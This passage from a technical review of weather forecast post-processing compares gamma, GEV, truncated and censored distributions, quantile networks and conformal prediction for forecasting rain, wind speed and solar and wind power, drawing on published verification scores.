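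The comparison method used the outcomes of past days with similar forecasts, without assuming a distribution family. The gamma method had better Brier scores for rain above 1, 10 and 25 mm. Its main advantage was issuing high probabilities of heavy rain more often without becoming less reliable. Similar past days are scarce when the forecast is extreme, even with 11 years of data, but a fitted curve can extrapolate from ordinary days.

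### Gamma against GEV for rain

*Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model* (Baran and Nemoda, 2015) simplified the method and compared it with Scheuerer's censored GEV. It made the gamma's mean an affine function of the ensemble members and its variance an affine function of the ensemble mean. The observations were 24-hour totals, 20,522 from the Pacific Northwest and 1,180 from Hungary. The target coverage is the same as in the wind tests, 77.8% and 83.3%. The last column gives the percentage improvement over the raw ensemble in the Brier score for whether it rains at all.

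| Data and forecast | CRPS (mm) | Coverage (%) | Width (mm) | Rain or no rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pacific Northwest** | | | | |
| Censored, shifted gamma | 2.252 | 80.5 | 8.35 | 39.3 |
| Censored GEV | 2.283 | 79.9 | 8.68 | 40.3 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 2.357 | 83.4 | 9.52 | 41.9 |
| Raw ensemble | 2.929 | 68.0 | 8.60 | 0 |
| **Hungary** | | | | |
| Censored, shifted gamma | 0.465 | 89.2 | 2.19 | 9.4 |
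| Censored GEV | 0.477 | 86.5 | 2.19 | 16.6 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.532 | 93.7 | 2.85 | 15.1 |
| Raw ensemble | 0.485 | 84.2 | 2.44 | 0 |

The gamma's CRPS was better than the GEV's by 1.4% in the Pacific Northwest and 2.5% in Hungary, but the GEV better predicted whether it would rain and had flatter PIT histograms.

Paired tests favoured the gamma, with statistics of −5.2 in the region with 83 stations and −2.8 in the region with ten. The extreme correction for correlated stations used earlier would reduce both to less than 1 in size, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

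The spread rule may also explain part of the gap, as in the wind comparisons. Baran and Nemoda's gamma widens with the ensemble mean, whereas Scheuerer's GEV widens with the differences between members. When Baran and Nemoda based the gamma's spread on those differences instead, it became significantly worse. They did not report a GEV whose spread follows the ensemble mean.

### Solar and wind power

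Solar power needs a limit at each end. Dividing the output by the plant's nominal power puts it between 0 and 1. A doubly censored normal then moves the probability below 0 onto 0 and the probability above 1 onto 1:

$$P(0)=\Phi\Bigl(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\Bigr),\qquad P(1)=\Phi\Bigl(\frac{\mu-1}{\sigma}\Bigr).$$

With $\mu=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.2$, censoring gives a 31% chance of full output and a 2.3% chance of output below half. Truncating at both ends would give full output no probability and multiply the chance of every range below it by 1.45, raising the chance of output below half to 3.3%. Censoring is the better match for a plant whose inverters cap its output, because the plant can run exactly at its limit.

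Mayer, Baran and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods*, tested this distribution at seven Hungarian solar plants. They used a physical model of each plant to convert 51 ECMWF weather forecasts into 51 power forecasts for the next day, then trained the post-processing methods on data from 2019 to 2022 and tested them on data from 2023. The table gives scores as percentages of the average daytime output. The reliability term is the part of the CRPS that comes from miscalibration.

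| Forecast | Family | CRPS | Reliability term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | none | 21.33 | 7.63 |
| EMOS | doubly censored normal | 18.95 | 1.66 |
| Neural network (DRN) | doubly censored normal | 18.58 | 1.97 |
| Linear quantile regression | none | 18.65 | 0.46 |
| Best quantile network | none | 18.18 | 0.44 |

Dropping the distribution family improved the neural network's CRPS by 0.40 points, much less than the 2.75 points by which the DRN beat the raw ensemble. But the censored normal forecasts were clearly less well calibrated than those of the quantile methods. On mornings when clear sky was forecast, their intervals were narrow, while the quantile methods gave some probability to much lower output in case clouds appeared. A normal distribution cannot extend far downwards without also widening upwards, and censoring turns the extra width above into a higher probability of full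 output.

The test gives little information about the point mass at zero, because Mayer and colleagues removed every daytime reading of zero, treating it as a sign of a fault or maintenance. They also note that four years of training data favour flexible methods, and that a fixed family may do better with less data.

*Probabilistic wind power forecasts with an inverse power curve transformation* (Messner, Zeileis and colleagues, 2014) uses the manufacturer's power curve to convert observed power back into wind speed, then fits a linear regression to the speeds. The regression must be censored because the curve is flat at both ends. When a turbine is at full power, for example, we know only that the wind was at least strong enough to produce full power. These simple models did as well as or better than non-linear ones.

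Suppose a turbine starts at 3 m/s and reaches full power at 12 m/s, and the wind forecast is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 2.5 m/s. Ignoring storm shutdowns, the chance of full power is $1-\Phi(0.8)\approx21\%$ and the chance of no power is $\Phi(-2.8)\approx0.3\%$. Every speed below 3 m/s gives zero output, so the power forecast doesn't depend on how a family divides its probability between 0 and 3 m/s.

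### Gamma and truncated logistic distributions for wind

The gamma distribution, without the shift or the censoring, and the truncated logistic from the gust study are also candidates for wind speed. The next table applies both to the earlier windy day, with mean 10 m/s and standard deviation 2.5 m/s, and gives probabilities in per cent.

| Forecast | Below 5 m/s | Above 15 m/s | Above 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
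| Truncated normal | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.003 |
| Truncated logistic | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.07 |
| Gamma | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.07 |
| Log-normal | 0.4 | 3.8 | 0.17 |

The gamma and the truncated logistic give the same chance of a gale, more than 20 times the chance under the truncated normal. They differ at the low end, where the gamma's skewness leaves little probability for a wind much lighter than forecast.

These differences match the PIT histograms in *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting on a grid*, which covered 286 German stations in 2012. The truncated normal's upper tail was too light. The gamma fitted the upper tail better but gave too little probability to low wind speeds. The truncated logistic fitted both tails, and its histograms were almost perfectly flat.

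With 70 training days, the mean CRPS for the midday wind was 0.676 m/s for the truncated logistic, 0.680 for the truncated normal, 0.683 for the gamma and 0.960 for the raw ensemble. The truncated logistic was as good as the truncated normal or slightly better at every time of day and with every training period.

All three families used the same formulas for the location and spread, so this comparison isolates the effect of the family better than the tests of the GEV against the truncated normal do. The best and worst families differed by only 1%. The truncated logistic does not fit every quantity well, since its lower tail was slightly too heavy in the later study of German gusts.

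The gamma has one advantage on calm days. With a mean of 2 m/s and a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, it gives an 11% chance of wind below 0.5 m/s, compared with 4% for the log-normal and 16% for the truncated normal. Halving the threshold to 0.25 m/s reduces the gamma's probability to a third of its value, which is closer than either of the other two to the quarter suggested by the vector argument.

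### Keeping the bound without a family

The simplest way to remove negative values is to clip them to zero after fitting. This amounts to censoring, so it never worsens the CRPS. But Li (2026), in *Nonnegativity Shapes Predictive Uncertainty*, points out that clipping leaves the distribution above zero unchanged. If ignoring the bound has distorted the fit, the upper tail stays distorted.

Suppose the true distribution is exponential with mean 1, and a forecaster fits a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The normal puts 16% of its probability below zero, and its 99th percentile is 3.33, whereas the true one is 4.61. Clipping negative values to zero leaves the forecast's 99th percentile unchanged and raises its mean from the correct value of 1 to 1.08.

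Li instead builds the bound into the fit, for observations made up of many values, such as daily runoff in many river catchments.

1. The model represents each list as a sum of non-negative patterns.
2. The size of each pattern depends on the weather through a Gaussian process, a flexible random function, with negative values set to zero.
3. Changing a dispersion parameter produces several fits, each of which may describe a different feature of the distribution best.
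4. A validation step picks the best fit separately for the mean, the spread, the asymmetry and further features of the shape. A formula then combines them into one set of quantiles.

In simulations, this combination reduced the error in the 99th, 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles by 17 to 22% compared with the best single fit. The single fits also respected the bound, so the improvement comes from combining them.

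A neural network can respect the bound more directly by constraining its outputs to be non-negative. *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing* (2025) describes one for solar irradiance that outputs eight possible values and is trained to minimise their CRPS. This approach had previously beaten a network that predicted the parameters of a censored normal on Chilean data.

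Conformal prediction adjusts the intervals of any forecast according to how often they have recently missed. For a 90% interval, each miss widens later intervals nine times as much as each success narrows them, so the width settles where one outcome in ten falls outside. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* applied this method to three weather models based wholly or partly on AI. It adjusted the quantile levels rather than the amounts of rain, so it did not subtract a margin that could push the lower limit below zero. The adjusted intervals had coverage closer to the target than the censored GEV's, and the CRPS was almost the same as for the raw forecasts.

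Exact zeros are a problem for this method too. In parts of Antarctica, the lower limit, the upper limit and the recorded precipitation were often all zero. The interval then always contains the outcome, and only issuing an empty interval on some days would reduce its coverage to 90%.

Coverage also remained too low on days of extreme precipitation, for which the method does not guarantee coverage. The forecaster's dilemma again explains part of this shortfall, because the researchers selected those days by their observed precipitation.
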